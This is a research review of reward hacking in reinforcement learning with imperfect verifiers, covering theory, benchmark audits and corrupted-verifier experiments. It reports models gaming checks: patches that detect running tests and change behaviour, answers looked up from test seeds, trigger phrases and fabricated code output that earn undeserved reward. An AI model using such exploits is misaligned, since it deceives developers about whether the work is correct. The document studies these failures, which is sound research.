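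The consequences for forecasting are worse, because results at small n depend mainly on the lenient end of the curve and results at large n on the strict end, and the two ends need not resemble each other. For any best-of-n curve that levels off below perfect accuracy over the observed range of n, some scores match it arbitrarily closely over that range but lead to 0% accuracy in the limit, and others to 100%. Even a concave curve doesn't rule out accuracy eventually approaching 100%. In one experiment on a grade-school mathematics question, different judges gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. The best-of-n law for reward models did extrapolate well, but that relied on a regularity that the pass-or-fail setting doesn't guarantee.

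### Random errors

The simplest model of training with a faulty verifier assumes that its mistakes are random. It accepts any wrong response with one fixed probability and rejects any correct response with another. A correct response then earns, on average, one minus the rejection rate, and a wrong one earns the accepted-error rate. The difference is

$$J = 1 - (\text{accepted-error rate}) - (\text{rejected-correct rate})$$

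which statisticians call Youden's index. Because GRPO measures each reward against the group's mean, only this difference guides learning. The average advantage of a correct response over a wrong one is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation of motion. If b is the probability that the policy gives a wrong response to a prompt and η is the learning rate, then

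$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. Wrong responses disappear when J is positive and displace correct ones when J is negative, while at zero training favors neither. A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong responses and rejects 30% of correct ones has J = 0.4, so in this model training still ends at perfect accuracy, provided the starting policy sometimes gives a correct response. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, verifier errors affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

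They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but their analysis of late training implies a much larger delay. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the probability of a wrong response eventually falls as 1/t². If it rejects any fixed fraction of correct responses, that probability falls only as 1/t, so reducing it a further hundredfold takes a hundred times as long instead of ten times. With a finite training budget, slow learning can therefore look very much like a failure to learn.

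Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Python problems for two passes through the data. Validation accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that runs at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

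The formula can explain the direction of that difference because σ depends on the mix of errors. If 80% of responses are wrong, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 60% of correct ones has J/σ = 0.82. If the two rates are swapped, J is still 0.3, but J/σ falls to 0.63 because accepting 60% of the wrong responses raises σ.

The important weakness is the assumption that errors are random. For example, a verifier whose only mistake is to accept any response containing a certain phrase has a nearly perfect J of 0.99 if 1% of wrong responses contain the phrase. But if the policy learns to put the phrase in every response, the verifier accepts all of them, right or wrong, and J falls to zero. J depends on the policy as well as the verifier, so it can change during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes from controlled experiments that neither the overall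 error rate nor J reliably predicts training when errors follow a pattern. Natural errors can be milder. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), where unit tests had real gaps but J was positive, accepted errors declined in one of three model families and persisted without multiplying in the other two, although the random-error model predicts that they should die out.

### When correctness falls as reward rises

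Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, drop the assumption that errors are random. Their fixed verifier accepts every correct response and a particular set of wrong ones. They treat training as smooth ascent along the exact gradient of the acceptance rate p, so p can never fall, but the hacked share q can rise or fall.

The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). Differentiating it shows that correctness falls exactly when

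$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as more of the accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more responses pass. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted responses rises from 20% to 40%, the reward rises by ten points but correctness falls from 40% to 36%.

To find what moves q, Moya and colleagues divide responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group there is a direction s in the model's parameter space that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The log-odds of an accepted error against a correct response, z, then change at the rate

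$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\left[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2\right]$$

The last term, the hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. The other term, leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. It can also be negative, which counteracts the bias.

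Suppose the policy has only three possible responses, one of each kind, with a separate adjustable number for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share q grows only if it already exceeds one half. The KL optimum left q unchanged because it multiplied the probabilities of all accepted responses by the same factor. Plain gradient ascent instead raises the number for the more probable accepted response faster, so that response's share grows. Rad and colleagues find the same tendency among correct solutions, where GRPO concentrates on whichever type was most common at the start.

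In a real network the responses share parameters, and leakage need not be negative. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple policy with shared parameters from three initial hacked shares. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Of all the theoretical results here, the 30% run is closest to the curve measured on reward models, but its fall came from the path of training rather than from a proxy that overrated unusual responses.

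### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a record of every prompt, response, verdict, parameter and gradient from a training run can't, on its own, show whether the verifier accepted any wrong responses. Training uses the verifier's verdicts and never correctness itself, so if the verdicts are the same, the record has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. Any alarm that uses only the record therefore goes off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

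Knowing that the verifier accepts some wrong responses doesn't help to identify them. For any accepted response and any method of judging it, some assignment of right and wrong fits all the verifier's verdicts and makes the method wrong about that response at least half the time. Training can't be relied on to suppress these errors either, because two assignments that fit the verdicts can swap the correct responses and the accepted errors. An update that suppresses errors under one assignment then suppresses correct responses under the other. Adding a KL penalty can't guarantee the desired result, because the penalty uses only the policy and the reward.

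These results concern guarantees across every possible assignment, and they do not show that detection fails in practice. Someone who reads a program and sees that it hard-codes the expected test outputs knows that it is wrong, because they know something about the task that the verdicts don't contain. The proofs show that some such knowledge has to come from outside the verifier, and that logging more of the run cannot replace it.

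Moya and colleagues use audits to check whether accepted responses are really correct. Their correction lowers the probability of the errors that the audits find. Without further adjustment, this could also suppress correct responses that resemble those errors, so they remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient. The probability of acceptance then grows at the same instantaneous rate as it would without the correction. Because every accepted response is either correct or an error, any probability the correction takes from errors must go to correct responses. The hacked share falls if the audits cover all the errors the policy produces and the correction outweighs bias and leakage. To lower the absolute probability of errors as well, the correction must reduce it faster than the reward gradient alone would raise it.

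They tested this on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on responses of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted by the verifier, and 40% were wrong and rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them.

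The collapse shows how far reward and correctness can diverge under a plain pass-or-fail check, though the researchers had taught the model the error in advance and put it in the prompt. The recovery also had favourable conditions, since a short program can compute the right digits, and a developer with an audit that reliable and easy to run would use it as the verifier.

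## How often checkers are wrong before training begins

Before training, researchers can estimate how often a verifier accepts incorrect responses and rejects correct ones by running it on a fixed set of responses whose correctness they already know. This audit provides independent information about correctness that training records lack, but only for the responses in the set.

### Answer checkers

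Audits of answer checkers often report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. For rule-based checkers in mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report precision of at least 0.99 but average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general-science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

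*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) investigates which forms of answer cause these rejections. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a period at the end. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites has made an error, so nobody needs to judge the case by hand.

The four checker configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the percentages are based on somewhat different sets. The two lowest figures came from the same library, math-verify, under two answer-extraction settings that disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the errors under math-verify's default setting, which could accept an expression but reject it when a period was added.

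The configuration that scored 87.3% had a different fault, which was that it failed to process some rewrites and returned no verdict on them. It accepted all the others. It was also the only one of the four to accept answers that were off by one. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. This error is completely systematic, but it would be hard to exploit because a policy would first have to get within 0.01% of the right answer.

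Xin's percentages are not estimates of recall in training, because real responses don't contain trailing periods and unusual notation in the proportions Xin used, and a model can learn to avoid a form the checker rejects.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

For code, EvalPlus, a 2023 project, expanded the HumanEval test suites 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extra tests lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes, by up to 19.3–28.9%. Many programs that had counted as correct were therefore failing on inputs that the original tests never tried. But longer test suites can also reject correct programs. In an audit of MBPP, another set of short Python problems, only about half the programs that passed the original tests and failed extended ones were wrong.

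Later audits focus on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue and the project's code and must write a patch, a set of changes that resolves the issue. The patch passes if it makes certain failing tests succeed and breaks no regression tests. The project's own fix serves as the reference patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for fairness.

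A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes one for the algebra library SymPy that passed but didn't raise an error that the reference patch correctly raises.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) searched for patches that pass the tests without solving the issue on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, a language model was given the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and proposed up to three such patches. Rajan ran each one and counted it only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the reference patch on some input. One successful patch detected when two particular test functions were running and changed its behaviour only then.

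With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted at least one such patch. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs. Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5%, from an earlier version of the audit. Rajan has since lowered that figure because, on three tasks, the only "exploits" that passed were the correct fix or behaved like it.

The result depends on the attacker and the definition of a wrong patch. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference patch, as a policy in training normally can't, its success rate fell to 32%. A patch may also differ from the reference and still be valid. When Rajan counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the reference visible. All the tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

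An attack rate is the share of tasks on which an attacker can find a wrong patch that the tests accept. The hacked share can be much lower, because a model trying to solve the task may seldom write such a patch. Rajan estimated something close to the hacked share from patches that had passed their tests and entered the training data of an open coding agent. Among 873 patches that were not copies of the reference, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case described in the issue, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One of these wrong fixes recognized the random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table. No human checked these judgments, and two further model reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%.

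For a training run, the hacked share describes the wrong answers that the policy already produces and the checker accepts, while the attack rate suggests how many more the policy might discover. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but a strict review of 1,344 passing patches from leading models confirmed only 12 wrong fixes.

*Veritas* (2026) reports a much higher rate for DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its tests by hand to accept any implementation that does what the task requires. The researchers removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks. This method works without an attacker, but a missing block may not cause a serious fault. When the researchers removed single lines instead, incomplete patches received full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least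 18 of them the missing line was only a comment or documentation.

### Tests that reject correct programs

The same benchmarks also reject correct code. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. The tests for 35.5% of the tasks required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. The tests for another 18.8% checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

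OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be about 16%. Choosing tasks this way also tends to miss lenient tests, because a task that accepts wrong patches is easier to pass. The two results are therefore compatible, although OpenAI emphasizes correct code that fails and Rajan emphasizes wrong code that passes.

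OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of all 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

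The benchmark's maintainers then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes. After those repairs, Rajan still found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks accepted patches that did not meet the requirements. One such patch implemented a query rewriter as a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

Sometimes the tests are sound but the harness, the code that runs them, is at fault. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) tested its own SWE-bench harness on the reference patches, and the harness rejected the correct patch on 23 of 50 tasks. In nine cases, the harness used the wrong program to run the tests for Django and SymPy. Running known-correct solutions through the harness is a simple way to catch such mistakes, but it can't reveal whether wrong solutions also pass.

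### Why the direction of error varies

When answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct responses. A correct answer can be written in many forms, and the checker's rules have to recognize each one, while a wrong number rarely matches the reference by accident. Tests check a program's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, so the program can be written in any form but only has to be right on those inputs. If every test follows from the task description, correct programs pass, and the only errors are wrong programs that also pass. Tests reject correct programs when they require something that the description does not.

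How often tests reject correct solutions depends partly on who writes them. Developers write a software project's tests to check one particular change, and those tests may depend on names and details that another valid solution would not share. A language model writing tests may misunderstand the intended behaviour. When Rajan asked one to write tests that would block known exploits, the reference patch failed 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that used the reference patches to generate stronger tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 53 of the tasks, the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and the researchers had to revise or remove those tests.

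The choice of test inputs matters more than their number. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose among 64 candidate programs using either random inputs or inputs from official test suites. On USA Computing Olympiad problems, 16 official inputs worked much better than 64 random ones, which seldom included the unusual cases that expose a wrong program.

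Judge models usually err by accepting answers they should reject, according to Gupta and Joshi. A proof checker can also confirm a proof of a formal statement that misstates the intended problem.

### Fuzzing a verifier

Software engineers find bugs by fuzzing, running a program on large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this method to verifiers before training. Ray's system alters responses in known ways, for example by putting the right number somewhere in the text but a different number at the end. It then compares the verifier's decisions with those of a stricter version. Any response that the verifier accepts but the stricter version rejects points to a possible bug.

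Ray built faulty verifiers for arithmetic, structured requests to software tools, and short programs. They accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong responses, respectively, while the strict versions accepted none. These rates don't estimate how often real verifiers fail, because Ray introduced the bugs deliberately and designed the responses to trigger them.

The faulty arithmetic checker accepted the first matching number it found. Requiring a marked final answer cut its accepted-error rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. The checking of tool requests improved most when the checker tested the values in the request as well as the names of the required fields.

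Ray also ran math-verify on 100 of the arithmetic responses. It accepted all 40 correct ones and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those 10 contained the correct value but lacked the marked final answer that Ray required, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the rules of the task. A stricter checker accepted all 40 correct responses and rejected all 60 wrong ones. Ray warns that strict checkers can reject valid formats, though this one did not in this small set.

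Fuzzing can find wrong answers that a checker accepts but that an audit of ordinary model outputs would miss. It can't show whether a particular policy would produce them. When Ray used simple search to optimize responses against the faulty arithmetic verifier, the average reward reached 0.97, while only 15% of the responses were correct according to the strict version. But the search chose from prepared templates, some of which already triggered the bugs.

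### Errors within a group of samples

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so an average error rate may not show how errors affect training. If a checker rejects fractions and all eight responses to a prompt are correct fractions, the model learns nothing from the group. If only half are fractions and the checker accepts the rest, training pushes the model away from writing fractions. Random errors would be spread more evenly across prompts.

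Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors in the same group. A standard formula from survey sampling converts a correlation ρ among k responses into an effective number of independent responses:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

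With k = 8 responses and a correlation of ρ = 0.53, averaging reduced verifier errors only as much as it would with 1.70 independent responses. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

The shared form of the answers is only one possible explanation. If the checker makes more errors on hard prompts, its errors will cluster by prompt even if they are independent within each group. Xin did not separate the two effects, so the correlation is better evidence that errors cluster than of why they do. The correlation also relies on rule-based comparisons with reference answers, not on the human labels that Xin collected for another part of the study.

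### When the outputs change

A checker's error rates on a fixed set of responses may stop applying once training changes the responses. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of such a shift, although it compares different models rather than following one model through training. In the study, 15 language models judged one another's solutions without a reference answer. On mathematics problems, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

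Its accepted-error rate thus rose from 32% to 83%. If it accepted 95% of correct solutions in both cases, J in the random-error model would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. Zhou and colleagues measured these rates on problems that every model sometimes got wrong, which limits the influence of problem difficulty. They found that weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

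This result is most relevant to judge models without a reference answer. A checker that compares only the final answer won't be misled by a consistent argument, but its recall can still change. Xin cites evidence that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models, because those models format their answers in more varied ways. Training can also make formats less varied. Xin cites a policy that came to use a single format in over 99% of its responses. If the checker accepts that format, it will reject fewer correct answers.

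Training can also expose faults that an audit of verdicts would miss. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training groups of AI agents to earn collective rewards. Its developers audited their training environments in advance but still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training. One public environment included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history. An agent that copied that fix would submit a correct patch, so the tests would be right to accept it.

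## Experiments with deliberately corrupted verifiers

Researchers can recreate the proxy–gold design with a verifier by taking a task that a program can check and corrupting the check. The policy trains on the corrupted verdicts as the proxy reward, and the original check supplies the gold score. Because they control how often the proxy errs and on which responses, they can test whether the kind of error matters more than the number.

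### Errors at random

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that a program passed. Each time a prompt came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse every test result for all 16 responses. Late in training, the average score on 90 validation problems was 0.890 without errors, 0.884 at an error rate of 20%, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. The difference at 20% could easily be chance, but the 95% confidence interval also allows a loss of 2.9 points.

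Reversing a whole group's results turns every advantage into its negative, so at an error rate of p the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At 20%, one group in five pushes the policy the wrong way and the other four outweigh it. At 50% the pushes cancel on average, and the validation score fell to 0.355, with large differences between runs. (A small penalty for badly formatted responses, which the researchers left uncorrupted, complicates this account slightly.)

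Reversing the results of individual responses lowered the best score more than reversing the results of whole groups, because it changes which responses in a group look better. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, although only two runs used individual reversals.

According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Lv and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2025 that training tolerates random flips of up to 40% of labels with little loss. Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of 8.4 points at that rate, so there is probably no general tolerance threshold, and they don't claim to have found one.

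A faulty verifier can be much less useful for selecting answers than for training. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same faulty verifiers to train a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and to choose among 32 answers from the untrained model. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that exact rewards gave, while selection kept only 57%.

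Training averages the verifier's errors over many responses, but selection uses the verifier to pick a single answer. Suppose one of 32 answers is correct. A verifier that flips 10% of its verdicts will probably accept the correct answer, but will also accept about three of the 31 wrong ones. A random choice among the accepted answers is right only about 27% of the time.

Hou also argues that GRPO's normalization exactly cancels the first-order effect of the flips, which on average only shrink and shift the reward. This claim is too strong because the flips also change the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. If 20% of responses are correct, a 10% flip rate reduces the average advantage of a correct response over a wrong one from 2.5 to about 1.8. The optimizer, Adam, may make up some of the difference because it rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient.

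When Hou rewarded only the format of the answer, training kept 30% and 16% of the improvement, even though 97% of responses had the right format. At first these runs seemed to have nearly perfect accuracy because the validation code used the training reward. Such experiments are informative only if the gold score comes from the uncorrupted check.

### Wrong answers in the key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the reference answers instead of the verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose reference answers were the model's own mistakes. An earlier study had found that training on these labels was nearly as good as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the labels and found that about 16% were actually right, often because the original reference listed only one of several valid answers.

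Removing those problems left 12,769 with wrong answers. Training on them gave accuracy 8.5–10.0% lower than training on clean data across competition-style benchmarks, no better than rewarding the model only for putting an answer in a box. However, the average training reward was 149% higher than on clean data, because the model already tended to give the wrong answers that were now rewarded.

When random flips are redrawn each time, a policy can't learn which wrong responses will pass. A wrong label, by contrast, rewards the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up and rejects every correct one, so J for that problem can't be above zero. A wrong label can do harm even if the model never matches it. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as reference answers, which a model would rarely produce, accuracy fell 6.7–27.8% below that of the untrained model.

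The two papers' data conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's largest losses came from an answer key in which every answer was wrong, while Plesner and colleagues' small losses came from error rates of 30% or less. With 10% of labels wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of about 1.5%, which is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' result at the same rate. At 50%, wrong labels reduced performance by a few percentage points, but whole-group reversals ruined training. When half the labels were wrong, the other half of the problems still had correct answers that the policy could learn from every time, whereas reversing half of all groups leaves no reliable signal on any problem. A wrong answer to one problem is also seldom rewarded on another.

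Real labelling errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62% of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to be translated into database queries, and corrected them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected set. The models had 32 to 685 billion parameters, so the harm isn't confined to small models.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

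A verifier's error is more dangerous when a model can exploit it with the same trick on every problem. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* adds such errors to an otherwise exact checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. It trains a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run lasts 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. Both models start at roughly 20% accuracy.

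| Error added to the checker | Qwen accuracy after training (%) | OLMo accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
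| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the checker rejected a common format, the policy stopped using it and then learned almost normally. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model learned to evade the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

When the checker accepted near misses, the gold score leveled off early. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so almost every response earned the same reward and the policy had little to learn from.

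The two trigger words had very different effects because the policies learned more than the words themselves. With "Certainly", they began with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote code-like text and made up its output without running anything. A made-up answer earned as much reward as a correct one, so training did not push the policies back toward doing the arithmetic.

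To predict which triggers are harmful, the researchers define a conditional advantage. If S_t is the set of responses that contain trigger t, and A*(y) is a response's advantage under the exact checker, then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that responses containing the trigger are more often correct than other responses to the same problems. The researchers measured this value for three-word phrases in the OLMo model's initial responses. They then did a separate training run for each of about 60 phrases, in which the verifier accepted any response containing that phrase.

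Rewarding frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt, and the gold score ended at 0.02. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The model learned to solve the problems without the phrase, and the gold score reached 0.89. Rewarding phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually produced a plateau, even when they were less common. Rewarding "to the result", for example, left the gold score at 0.68.

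The outcome therefore depends on both how common the behaviour is and how well it goes with correct answers, but damage isn't proportional to the product of the two. Rewarding "let me verify" did almost no damage, even though its product is about half that of "reason step by".

To be exploited, a trigger also has to be something the policy writes during training, and it has to earn the undeserved reward reliably. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault in its checker had no effect. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, neither of the main models learned to exploit it. Using the exact checker on one step in ten largely fixed the plateaus, but it was needed on every second step to prevent collapse.

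The checker's initial error count was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided allowance pushes the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate the answer. The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

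### Scoring explanations exactly

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) scored a model's explanations as well as its answers. Their task uses sets of access rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the decision regardless of the other features, and which no longer does so if any feature is removed from it.

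The model explains a decision by citing features. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of features in the best-matching minimal reason that the model cites. The gold score is the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose a decision has one minimal reason, with three features. Before any penalties, the model scores 1 if it cites only those three. If it also cites five irrelevant features, precision falls to 3/8, recall stays at 1 and the score is about 0.55.

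Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different gold scores, counting ties as half. Training with exact rewards raised the gold score on unseen rule sets from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and to 0.905 in another.

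| Verifier used for training | Selection error | Final gold score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: rewards citing enough features to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall only: ignores irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Outcome only: checks the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 | Starvation |
| Noise: misreads each feature's citation 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
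| Coarse categories: confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Outdated rules: one rule is missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Judge model: identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 | No harm |

The padding runs are the clearest cases of overoptimization. In one sufficiency run, the gold score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the proxy score ended at 0.940. The model increasingly cited irrelevant features because the sufficiency verifier never penalizes an extra feature. Its responses didn't get longer, so a check on length alone would have missed the padding.

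In 137 of the 150 steps, there was no learning signal because the model already stated the right decision in almost every response, and the outcome-only verifier gave those responses the same reward.

The noisy verifier did nearly as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, but its score was below the gold score rather than above it. A falling gold score therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy has exploited its verifier. Plesner and colleagues' error rates are similar but measure something different, so the harm here doesn't necessarily contradict their results. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts the verdict on about 80% of responses. At a 5% misreading rate, the gold score reached 0.821, close to the lower of the two exact-reward runs.

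Selection error alone can't rank the damage, because the outcome-only verifier had the highest error but stopped teaching before it could do the most harm. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply the selection error s by u, the share of training steps that have any learning signal:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u$$

Damage is the gold score after exact training minus the gold score after training on the degraded verifier. The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them, and the formula explained 92% of the variation across 13 runs. The suggested explanation is that an overrating verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can learn, whereas an underrating one mostly wastes good examples. The fit was retrospective because it relies on an audit made after those 13 runs had finished.

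They then repeated the experiments with different software, a second base model and several other changes. The four outcomes recurred wherever they ran the full set of verifiers. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten replication runs, and the damage was clear in seven. Overrating again did more damage than underrating for the same s and u, but the size of the difference was very uncertain.

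The two coefficients did not replicate; they fell to 0.565 and 0.175, and the sufficiency verifier's damage dropped from 0.218 to between 0.017 and 0.096. Differences in adapter size, numerical precision and the amount of training didn't explain these drops. A better starting model did increase the damage in one run, from 0.017 to 0.087, when the second base model received more preliminary training. Selection error thus helped predict which verifiers would be harmful, but the original coefficients didn't predict how harmful they would be.

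The exact gold score also has limits. On rules adapted from real software, the padded model got the highest average score of any version tested, even though its precision tied for the lowest, because the harmonic mean used as the score favored padding on those rules.

### The shape and the formula

None of these five studies fits the gold score as a function of KL divergence in its main results. Most track the gold score over training steps, and Arunkumar and colleagues relate the final damage to selection error. The studies therefore do not show whether Gao and colleagues' formula holds for verifiers.

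Gao and colleagues' coefficients also varied with the proxy and its data, so a different coefficient in a new setup wouldn't by itself count against such a formula. But their coefficients varied smoothly with proxy size, which made extrapolation plausible. In the arithmetic experiments, changing the trigger from "Certainly" to "python" reduced Qwen's accuracy from 64.3% to 0.6%, so a developer would have to know which behaviour the verifier's error rewards before fitting any curve.

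Some experiments do show the gold score rising and then falling. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge, the Qwen model's gold score rose from 0.487 to 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. They call this consistent with overoptimization, but it was a single run, and the judge's reward was measured on training problems while the gold score came from unit tests on validation problems. In one arithmetic experiment, where the verifier accepted near misses, the score plateaued and then declined more mildly.

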